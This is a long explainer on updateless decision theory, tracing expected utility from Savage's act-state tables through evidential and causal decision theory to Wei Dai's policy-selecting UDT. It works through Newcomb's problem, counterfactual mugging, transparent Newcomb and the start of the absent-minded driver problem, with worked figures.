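# Updateless decision theory and decision problems in which actions and beliefs are correlated

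## Why expected utility needs beliefs that do not depend on the choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. Under the standard rule, maximising expected utility, the agent gives each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest weighted average. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 in response to problems in which the probabilities change with the option being considered, so that the textbook form of the rule no longer gives one clear answer. UDT still maximises expected utility, but the agent chooses a whole policy, or the output of the computation that makes its decisions, instead of a single act.

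### Acts, states and outcomes

The textbook form goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 framed a decision as a table. The rows are acts, the options open to the agent on one occasion. The columns are states, the ways the world might be, of which exactly one is actual. Each cell holds the outcome of doing that act in that state, with its utility. *Decision Theory*, a chapter of Michael Titelbaum's textbook, has the example of someone wondering whether to carry an umbrella:

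| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −1 |
| Leave it | −10 | 0 |

If this person thinks rain 30% likely, taking the umbrella is worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7, and leaving it is worth 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3. So the umbrella comes along. In general, writing P(s) for the probability of state s and U(a, s) for the utility of doing act a in that state, the expected utility of a is

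EU(a) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s), summed over all the states.

The term P(s) does not depend on the act a, so every row uses the same probability for a given column. This is fine for the weather, since carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. Because the probabilities are the same for every act, an act that is better than another in every column has the higher expected utility, whatever those probabilities are. Decision theorists call this dominance.

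Now take a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. If she is going to pass, she reasons, studying is wasted effort. If she is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too. So she should not study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins from this piece of reasoning, and Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts numbers on it:

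| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better by 4 in the left column, where she passes, and by 6 in the right, where she fails. It therefore has the higher expected utility for any probability p of passing, provided p is the same for both choices: studying is worth 9p − 8 and not studying 7p − 2, a difference of 6 − 2p, which is never less than 4. The arithmetic is correct, but the advice is terrible because whether she passes depends partly on whether she studies, so p should not be the same for both choices.

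There are two ways to fix the table. One, which Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965, is to give each row its own probabilities. Suppose the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Then studying is worth 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1 and not studying is worth 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study.

The alternative is to keep Savage's formula and choose better columns. Suppose the student sorts the possibilities into "I pass either way" (20%), "I pass only if I study" (70%) and "I fail either way" (10%). Studying doesn't change which of these is true, so one probability per column is enough again. Studying is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6, as before. The philosopher David Lewis later built a decision theory on columns of this kind, which he called dependency hypotheses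 because each one specifies how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on what it does.

*Decision Theory* explains that Savage saw that his formula fails when the state depends on the act, so he required choosing states that are independent of the act. Jeffrey worried that an agent may face a problem in which it cannot find such states. This worry matters for UDT because UDT also relies on finding something independent of the choice to assign probabilities to.

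In Jeffrey's own example, a country is deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons and knows that its rival will make the same choice. War is worse with the weapons (−100 against −50) and peace is better without them (50 against 0), so disarming dominates. A believer in deterrence puts the chance of war at 10% if the country arms and 80% if it disarms. On those beliefs, arming has an expected utility of −10 and disarming −30, so the country should arm. Someone who thinks the chance of war is the same either way should conclude that it should disarm. The decision can therefore turn on whether the states depend on the acts, and people may reasonably disagree about that.

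### What "independent" means

A state is logically independent of an act if every combination of the two is possible. The student's columns are logically independent of studying, since people do study and fail, so logical independence is too weak to rule out bad decision tables. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning that the agent performs the act does not change the state's probability: P(s | a) = P(s). It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. "Will pass" is neither probabilistically nor causally independent of studying.

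Those two tests usually agree, but they can give different answers. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, you should think heads somewhat likelier on the next toss, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. Evidential decision theory (EDT) requires states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while causal decision theory (CDT) requires them to be causally independent. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, both camps maximise expected utility and accept the formula above, but each accuses the other of making the student's mistake.

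Causal graphs can show the difference. Each arrow in a causal graph represents a direct influence of one variable on another. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives the smallest graph in which the problem can arise. In it, a hidden state influences both an act and an outcome, and the act also influences the outcome.

Conditioning on the act means revising one's probabilities as if one had just learned that the act takes place. News travels backwards along arrows as well as forwards, so the hidden state's probability moves from P(s) to P(s | a), and the act's expected utility is

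E[U | A = a] = Σ P(s | a) · U(a, s).

Intervening on the act means setting it from outside, which cuts every arrow leading into it. An act that one has set from outside carries no news about what would normally have produced it, so the hidden state keeps its old probability:

E[U | do(A = a)] = Σ P(s) · U(a, s).

A falling barometer needle is evidence of a storm, because air pressure drives both the needle and the weather. But someone who pushes the needle down with a finger learns nothing about the weather.

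An EDT agent maximises E[U | A = a], and a CDT agent maximises E[U | do(A = a)]. Both also condition on anything they have observed. The causal formula is Savage's formula with the states restricted to things the act does not influence. If no arrow runs from the hidden state to the act, P(s | a) equals P(s) and the two formulas agree.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes how one could estimate each quantity from data. For the evidential quantity, one could observe agents like the decision-maker in the same problem and record what they do and how they fare. For the causal quantity, one could randomly assign acts to those agents, making sure that nobody inside the problem could have foreseen the assignment. CDT therefore needs a causal graph to define interventions, in addition to the probabilities that EDT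 needs for conditioning.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that divided decision theorists, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Some time ago, a predictor forecast the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The predictor has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

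| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Treat dollars as utility, and take the 99% to hold whichever choice the agent makes. An evidential agent conditions on each act in turn. Given one-boxing, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full:

E[U | one box] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Given two-boxing, it is only 1% likely to be full:

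E[U | both boxes] = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

EDT recommends one box, by a margin of $979,000.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) reasons that its choice cannot change the contents of the box. Let q be the probability that the box is full. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so CDT recommends it however accurate the predictor is.

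q does affect how much money the causal agent expects to get, and it depends on what the agent believes about itself. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, q is 0.5, and it expects $500,000 from one-boxing and $501,000 from two-boxing. If it is sure that it will take both boxes, q falls to 0.01, and the amounts fall to $10,000 and $11,000. Two-boxing still has the higher expected value, so it is ratifiable, meaning that it looks best even on the assumption that the agent will do it, but the agent now expects only $11,000.

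The conflict can arise even when the predictor is not very accurate. With these sums of money, EDT favours taking one box as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues therefore argue that problems of the same shape are fairly common, since spouses, employers and parents all predict other people's choices somewhat better than chance. The conflict can also arise without a predictor. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which you think it 80% likely that your partner will decide as you do. If you confess, you get five years in prison if your partner also confesses and none if your partner stays silent. If you stay silent, you get eight years if your partner confesses and one if your partner also stays silent. Confessing is better whatever your partner does, but under the conditional probabilities its expected sentence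 is 4 years, compared with 2.4 for staying silent.

Savage's requirement on its own does not settle Newcomb's problem, as one can see by relabelling the columns. Nozick made the point in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column in *Scientific American* that Martin Gardner largely turned over to him. Let the states be "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong":

| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
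|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates now. The states have probabilities of 99% and 1% whichever act the agent performs, so Savage's formula, which uses one probability per column, applies unchanged. It gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. A causal theorist will reject this table because, once the forecast exists, the agent's act determines whether it was right. An evidential theorist will accept this table but reject the one whose columns are a full box and an empty box, since the probability of a full box depends on the act. The formula can therefore support either act, depending on whether the columns were chosen to be causally or probabilistically independent of what the agent does.

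Yudkowsky and Soares draw the graph with a variable for the agent's predisposition, the settled tendency to take one box or two. Arrows run from the predisposition to the act and to the prediction, from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box, and from both the act and the box's contents to the payoff. The predisposition is thus a common cause of the act and the prediction, just as air pressure is a common cause of the barometer needle's movement and the storm.

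An evidential agent that imagines one-boxing infers that it was predisposed to one-box, and therefore that the predictor foresaw this and put the million in the box. For a causal agent, do(A = one box) removes the arrow from predisposition to act, so the act is no longer evidence about what the box contains. The only remaining path from act to payoff is the direct one, on which taking both boxes adds $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes the same contrast in terms of imagined worlds. An evidential agent imagines a world in which everything correlated with its act has changed to match, while a causal agent changes only the act and its effects.

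One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes two leaves with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but upgrading doesn't make anyone rich. On their view, the one-boxers already had a million in front of them before they chose, and then left $1,000 behind. They add that a friend who had helped to fill the boxes would advise taking both, whatever was inside. These arguments have not produced agreement. Of the first 148 letters that *Scientific American* received after Gardner first described the problem, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Philosophers lean the other way. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

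Nozick's main reason for distrusting conditional probabilities was a story about heredity. A man knows that his father is either S or T, but not which. S carried a gene that kills people in their mid-thirties and also inclines them toward scholarship, and T did not. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. But becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, because the choice changes only the man's estimate of who his father is. In the better-known version, a gene or lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer.

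Evidential theorists reply with the "tickle defence". A gene of this sort would have to work through the man's inclinations, which he can notice before he acts. Once he has taken account of how attractive he finds academic life, choosing it gives him no further evidence about his father, so EDT permits the choice. The defence is plausible for realistic medical cases. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a version of EDT built on it also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it loses the result that drew many people to EDT.

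Nozick warned that a clear case like his story does not settle a difficult one just by resembling it, since whatever makes the difficult case difficult may also be a reason to decide it differently. Yudkowsky and Soares think they have found such a difference, because the predictor works from a model of how the agent decides and a gene does not. The standard graph does not represent this difference. Its common cause is a predisposition in one case and a gene in the other, and the intervention cuts the same arrow in both.

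### Two ways for independence to fail

The student's problem was easy because studying itself makes passing more likely. Conditioning on the act and intervening on it both account for this effect, and Savage's formula works again once the states are redefined so that they don't depend on the choice. The harder problems are those in which choice and outcome are linked in some way other than through the act's effects.

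In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is correlated with the contents of the opaque box, even though the act doesn't affect them. Whatever in the agent produces the choice also influences the prediction, which determines what is in the box. EDT takes every correlation into account, including this one, and this causes trouble for it in the case of the man and his two possible fathers. CDT ignores this correlation, so agents who follow it almost always find the opaque box empty.

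In other problems, the choice is connected with the agent's own situation in a way that its observations do not reveal. An agent can usually see where its earlier acts have brought it and condition on that. But suppose it sees exactly the same thing at two different moments and cannot remember whether it has been there before. Its belief about which moment this is, a self-locating belief, then depends on what it tends to do at such moments, because its act at the first determines whether it reaches the second. The standard example, from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), is an absent-minded driver who cannot tell two motorway exits apart. "This is the second exit" cannot be one of Savage's states, because its probability depends on how the driver chooses at exits.

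## How updateless decision theory redraws the graph

Whatever produces the agent's act also affects the predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem, and what the agent does at another identical-looking exit in the absent-minded driver problem. UDT treats the agent as choosing what produces the act, rather than the act itself, so the forecast and the behaviour at the other exit count as consequences of the choice.

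Dai set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and artificial intelligence. The post combined ideas already circulating there with some of Dai's own. Dai wrote it partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own proposal, timeless decision theory, soon. The entry *Updateless decision theories* in the online encyclopedia Arbital lists Vladimir Nesov as co-inventor.

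### The agent as a program

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with source code S. The algorithm receives an input X, a string of bits that encodes everything the agent remembers and perceives, and must return an output string Y, which is its decision. The question is what follows if S returns Y on input X, compared with some other string Z.

The most direct consequences of S's choice of output are inside other programs. If a program runs S as a subroutine on input X, it gets Y back, and what the program does next may depend on that output. Other programs don't contain S but contain something logically tied to it, such as a differently written subroutine that always gives the same output, or one that gives only the first bit of S's output. Choosing Y instead of Z changes how those programs run too. Dai calls these effects logical consequences. They matter for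 problems like Newcomb's because a predictor who works out what S will return is doing a calculation logically tied to S.

Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program that is, so S comes with a list of candidate world-programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on. A program's execution history is a complete record of how it runs. In the simplest case, the agent's preferences consist of a fixed probability for each world-program and a utility for each of its possible execution histories.

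The agent also needs a way to work out what each output would lead to, because having the source code of a whole world doesn't mean knowing how that world runs. Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" that takes a possible output and returns probabilities for the execution histories that would follow, and calls building one an open problem. S applies the mathematical intuition to each possible output and returns the output with the highest expected utility.

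An ordinary Bayesian agent updates on X by setting the probability of every world incompatible with X to zero and scaling up the rest. A UDT agent skips this step and leaves the probabilities of the world-programs unchanged. If a world-program never feeds X to S, and contains nothing logically tied to what S does with X, it runs the same way whatever S returns for X. It therefore adds the same amount to the value of every option, and the agent can ignore it.

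In everyday problems this gives the same answer as updating. Let P(X) be the prior probability of the worlds in which the agent observes X, and suppose that what the agent would do on observing X makes no difference in any other world. Then the expected utility of returning Y is

EU(Y) = P(X) · E[U | X, Y] + C,

where C is the contribution of the other worlds and does not depend on Y. The updating agent maximises E[U | X, Y]. Multiplying that by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the ranking of the options as it was, so both agents choose the same output.

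Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. It earns a logarithmic score, which rewards confidence in correct forecasts and penalises it in wrong ones. S takes as input the colours drawn so far. The function with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing returns the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. It gives 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would state the same probabilities.

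### Counterfactual mugging

Updating on X makes a difference when a world in which the agent does not observe X depends on how it would respond to X. In counterfactual mugging, a highly reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

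Dai writes this as a short program that takes the result of the toss as its input. The agent's balance starts at $100. On heads, the program runs S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, it never asks S for a decision. It runs Omega's prediction of what S returns on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". If Omega predicts perfectly, the final balances are:

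| Output of S on "heads" | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 |

Paying is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and refusing is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100. The UDT agent pays. An agent that updates on seeing heads throws out the right-hand column and compares $0 with $100, so it refuses. Causal and evidential agents both do this, although LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on UDT points out that either would agree to pay if someone asked before the toss. (Whether it is rational to hand over $100 once the coin has landed heads is a matter of dispute.)

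Paying can be the better choice even if Omega's predictions are only slightly better than useless. Let p be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S's output is to pay, and q the probability that it predicts payment if S's output is to refuse. Paying is worth 50 + 5,000p and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000q, so paying is better whenever p exceeds q by more than 0.01.

The table has the form Savage wanted, because each column's probability is the same whichever row the agent picks. Each row is an output of S on a particular input, whereas a row in Savage's umbrella table is an act on one occasion. The row therefore has a payoff even in the column where S never receives that input.

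### From single outputs to whole policies

The 2009 version, now known as UDT 1.0, has a flaw that Dai noticed within a few months. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both the original rule and the repair. In UDT 1.0, the agent receives X and gives each output Y the value

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over all the execution histories E.

The mathematical intuition M gives the probability M(X, Y, E) that the world-programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The options differ only in the algorithm's response to the input it actually received.

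Dai's counterexample is a game for two copies of the same agent. One copy receives the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must answer A or B without communicating. If the answers differ, each copy gets $10; otherwise, neither gets anything. Both copies want to maximize the total, so the best result is $20.

The copy that sees 1 compares answering A with answering B. The better answer depends on what the other copy does on seeing 2, but under the formula the first copy can't choose that. If it thinks the other copy is equally likely to answer A or B, each of its answers is worth $10. If it thinks the other copy will answer as it does, each is worth nothing. Either way the answers tie, and if the agent breaks ties alphabetically, both copies answer A and get nothing.

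A UDT 1.0 agent can win this game if it has the right mathematical intuition. For instance, if the agent is certain that copy 1 will answer A and copy 2 will answer B, each copy will choose the answer that differs from the one it expects of the other, and both expectations will come true. The opposite pair of expectations would work just as well, and UDT 1.0 gives the agent no reason to hold one pair over the other. The agent's designer would have to choose a pair and build it in.

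UDT 1.1 has the agent set its input aside and first choose a complete mapping f from inputs to outputs, which is a policy. In McAllister's notation, the value of a policy is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all the execution histories E,

where M(f, E) is now the probability that the world-programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest value. Only then does it look at its input X, and it returns f*(X). As long as it remembers f*, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

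There are four mappings in the game. "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are worth $20 each, and the other two are worth nothing. The tie between the best two is harmless because both copies do the same calculation before they look at their numbers, so any fixed way of breaking ties gives them the same mapping. If that mapping is "A on 1, B on 2", each copy looks up its own number and they give different answers.

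UDT 1.0 can also fail where there is a single best policy. LessWrong's entry describes an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and then asks for either $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. If the agent treats the simulated answer as independent of its own and thinks it will be $20 with probability r, then asking for $20 is worth 20r and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − r). The agent therefore asks for $10 if r is below 1/3. If it thinks the same way after heads and after tails, the simulated answer is also $10, as it expected. Under UDT 1.1, the agent compares the policies directly. Always asking for $20 is worth $20, always asking for $10 is worth $10, and asking for different amounts after heads and tails is worth nothing, so the agent always asks for $20.

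There is also a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that selects policies can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, while the reverse isn't true (Soares and Fallenstein, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, 2015). An agent that updates and then picks the best act for each observation is, in effect, following a policy. UDT 1.1 considers that policy along with the others, so the one it picks is at least as good by the prior and may be better.

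Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail problem as an example of a case in which CDT picks the wrong act. A researcher can read the source code of a rich AI system that trades stocks, and can predict perfectly what it will do. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million, and only a payment of $100 million from the system will stop it. Being very risk-averse, the researcher will release the virus only if the system is sure to pay. Once the virus is out, losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so a system that decides at that point pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A system with a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the researcher foresees the refusal and never releases the virus. The causal theorist can reply that paying is still the better act once the virus is out, but Soares and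 Fallenstein hold, for the same reason, that the system should refuse even after it sees the virus.

### A node above the act

Dai's proposal was about programs and had no causal graphs, so MacDermott and colleagues supply them. In what they call a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has a second variable above it, its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its other influences. The mechanism of the agent's act is its decision rule, which is the same as its policy when the agent has only one decision to make. The mechanism of the prediction is the predictor's way of making forecasts.

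In the earlier graph for Newcomb's problem, a predisposition influenced both the act and the prediction. The mechanised graph has no need of it. Two chains of arrows lead from the decision rule to the payoff:

- decision rule → act → payoff
- decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction → payoff

The second chain begins with an arrow from the decision rule to the prediction mechanism, because the predictor forecasts by studying how the agent decides. This chain and the arrow from the rule to the act account for the whole correlation between act and prediction. EDT still conditions on the act and CDT still intervenes on it, with the same results as before.

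An updateless agent intervenes one step higher. It picks the rule r that maximises

E[U | do(rule = r)].

Intervening on the rule cuts no arrows, because none lead into it. The act and the prediction are both effects of the rule, so both change with it. The agent must still be uncertain about something, which in Newcomb's problem is whether the predictor makes a mistake. The chance of a mistake is 1% under either rule, so a rule of taking one box is worth $990,000 and a rule of taking both is worth $11,000.

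These are the figures from the table that Nozick got by relabelling the columns "predictor right" and "predictor wrong". The causal theorist's objection to that table, that the act determines whether the forecast was right, doesn't apply when the rows are rules. A different rule would have led to a different forecast, and the forecast would have been just as likely to be right. The columns are therefore both causally and probabilistically independent of what the agent chooses, and Savage's formula can be used without first deciding between the two kinds of independence. For the same reason, conditioning on the rule gives the same result as intervening on it:

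E[U | rule = r] = E[U | do(rule = r)].

EDT and CDT disagree about whether to condition on the act or intervene on it. When nothing influences the rule, conditioning on the rule and intervening on it give the same result.

Yudkowsky and Soares make almost the same change in functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. They replace the predisposition with a variable for the output of the agent's decision function, and intervene on that. They also explain why an agent that knows it follows FDT doesn't take both boxes, even though it is nearly certain that it will take one box, and so 99% sure that the opaque box is full. To evaluate taking both, the agent has to imagine its decision function returning "both", and in that scenario the predictor has most likely foreseen this and left the box empty. The agent is confident that the box is full only because it expects to take one box,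 so that confidence doesn't apply when it considers taking both.

Moving the intervention doesn't change the recommended act when every correlation between the act and the rest of the world comes from the act's own effects. Yudkowsky and Soares show that EDT, CDT and FDT all agree in such problems, so the student should still study and the walker should still take the umbrella.

In Newcomb's problem, whether EDT does better than CDT depends on the strength of the arrow from the decision rule to the prediction. Sjölander (2026) calculates how strong it must be in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. His graph has a variable for the decision theory a person follows, which he compares to the decision rule of MacDermott and colleagues, and an arrow from it to the prediction. In his example, a policy-maker chooses which theory a whole population will follow. Let x be the small prize,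 z the large one, and Δ the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast if the population follows CDT instead of EDT. The CDT population gains x per person by taking the extra box, but loses an average of zΔ per person because the predictor fills fewer boxes. CDT therefore does better if Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes.

A predictor that is right 99% of the time about either population has a Δ of 0.98, so CDT loses badly. A predictor that uses only age, sex and education might also have a very good record if these happen to correlate with how people choose, but its forecast for any given person would be the same whichever theory the policy-maker had taught them. Δ would then be zero, and people who take both boxes would get $1,000 more. An agent that maximises E[U | do(rule)] would also take both boxes, because the rule has no influence on the prediction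 in this graph. However, age, sex and education would now influence both the rule and the prediction, so conditioning on the rule would no longer give the same result as intervening on it.

### When the agent can see the prediction

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see whether the large box holds $1,000,000 before choosing. The predictor filled that box if and only if it forecast that the agent would take only the large box on seeing it full. Suppose again that the forecast is right 99% of the time.

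A policy now has two parts, what to do on seeing the large box full and what to do on seeing it empty. Only the first part affects the prediction. The four possible policies, valued by the prior, are:

| If full | If empty | Chance that the box is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | 99% | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| One box | One box | 99% | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
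| Both boxes | Both boxes | 1% | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | 1% | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind when the large box is full and to take it when the large box is empty. Causal and evidential agents follow the third policy. Once they can see a million dollars, taking the other box as well just means $1,000 more, and EDT no longer has any news about the contents to take into account. They therefore nearly always find the large box empty. MacDermott and colleagues give the same two totals, $11,000 and $990,010. (Their footnote for the first prints $1,000,000 where the sum needs $1,001,000. As printed, it would come to $10,990.)

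It takes two changes to get from CDT to the better policy, and one can check this by making them one at a time.

Suppose the agent chooses a rule but still conditions on what it sees. It sees a full box, so it assigns probability 1 to the box being full under every rule. A rule of taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and a rule of taking both is worth $1,001,000, so it takes both. Now suppose the agent ignores what it sees but still intervenes on the act. Intervening cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the box is full with some fixed probability q whichever act the agent takes. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for any q, just as in the ordinary Newcomb problem. The agent takes one box only if it chooses the rule and also leaves the observation out of the calculation. This is why MacDermott and colleagues prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection", which covers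 only the choice of a rule.

The agent still needs its observation to follow the policy, because a policy specifies what to do on seeing a full box and what to do on seeing an empty one. But it doesn't use what it sees to decide which policy is best. FDT handles observations slightly differently in Yudkowsky and Soares's equations. There, the agent intervenes on the output of its decision function for the particular observation it has made, so a new observation changes which variable it intervenes on. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer the agent to choose whole policies, but that this makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

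In some versions of the problem, the predictor fills the large box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will take one box, with no mention of what the agent sees. An agent could then decide to take one box exactly when the large box is empty. Every forecast would be wrong, so no predictor could be 99% accurate about such an agent. The graph would also contain a loop, which causal graphs don't allow, because the act would influence the prediction and the prediction, which the agent can see, would influence the act. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by having predictions depend on the rule, which determines what the agent would do on seeing a full box, whether or not it ever sees one.

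Many people who would take one box in the original problem are reluctant to leave the $1,000 behind when they can see the million. In reply, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the case to Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take them to the city only if she believes they will pay her $1,000 on arrival, which she can predict with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying. The problem has the same structure as transparent Newcomb, with the rescue in place of the million, yet many people think the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions about such cases depend too much on how the story is told to be strong evidence. The comparison could equally be a reason to doubt the intuition about the hitchhiker. As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, paying may look right because most people think one ought to repay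 someone who saved one's life.

The other arguments for updateless decision theory don't rely on intuition. Causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves to take one box if they knew in advance they would face transparent Newcomb. An evidential agent would also pay for a blindfold, because it expects to do worse if it can see what is in the box. An updateless agent needs neither the commitment nor the blindfold, because it already acts as it would have bound itself to act and never expects to be worse off for having more information.

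A problem that rewards people for what they *would* do may not be a reasonable test of a decision theory. According to Arbital, updateless theories count a problem as fair if the payoff depends only on how the agent would behave given any input it might receive. Theories that update count a problem as fair if the payoff depends only on how the agent behaves given the inputs it did receive. Counterfactual mugging is fair by the first definition but not the second, because when the coin lands tails, the agent's payoff depends on how it would respond to a request that Omega never makes.

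### Six theories

MacDermott and colleagues sort decision theories into six types, using two distinctions. An agent can choose an act, conditioning on its observations ("updateful"), or choose a rule without conditioning on them ("updateless"). In either case, it can calculate expected utility by conditioning, by intervening in a graph of physical causes, or by intervening in a graph that also has arrows for logical consequences. In the table, "twin dilemma" means a prisoner's dilemma against an agent that runs the same source code.

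| Theory | Quantity it maximises | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U given act, observations] | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | E[U given do(act), observations], physical graph | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U given do(act), observations], logical graph | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U given rule] | One box | One box | Cooperate |
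| Updateless CDT | E[U given do(rule)], physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | E[U given do(rule)], logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

All three updateless theories take one box in transparent Newcomb, and all three updateful ones take both. The updateless theories include updateless CDT, which uses only physical causation. If the predictor studied the agent's rule before filling the boxes, the rule physically influenced the prediction, so one-boxing here doesn't require the idea, often associated with it, that logic can affect the past. Experimenters could test for this influence by randomly assigning decision rules to agents and observing what the predictor does. Logical arrows make a difference in the twin dilemma, where neither agent's rule physically influences the other's, and updateless CDT defects.

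As far as MacDermott and colleagues know, their paper is the first to describe updateful FDT. It is CDT with logical arrows, including one from the act back to the rule, on the idea that choosing an act logically affects what one's rule must be. They are more hopeful about updateless EDT, which they think is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only probabilities, not a causal graph, and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the one about the gene that causes both smoking and cancer.

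UDT itself is harder to classify. LessWrong's entry places it on the evidential side and quotes Nate Soares as saying that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's reliance on causal graphs and hopes for an approach based on conditioning. MacDermott and colleagues agree that Dai meant UDT to be evidential, but they prefer to group it with FDT because the two theories appear to treat the same things as depending on the agent's choice. They add that neither theory is defined precisely enough to settle the matter. McAllister's formula is compatible with both readings, because M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements f, and "if" could mean either conditioning or intervening.

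## Choices that change where the agent should think it is

There is no predictor in the problem of the absent-minded driver, so it shows whether choosing a policy helps with anything besides being predicted.

### The driver's plan

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver sits in a bar, planning the trip home. The first exit of the motorway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and a driver who reaches one can't remember whether they have already passed the other.

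Any plan has to treat the two exits alike. Always turning off is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1, but the driver can do better by tossing a coin at each exit. If p is the probability of driving on, the driver gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up in the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin gives 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which gives 4/3. A random plan rarely beats every fixed one. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that it can do so for a lone decision-maker only if they may face the same decision twice on one journey without being able to tell the two occasions apart.

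### Second thoughts at the exit

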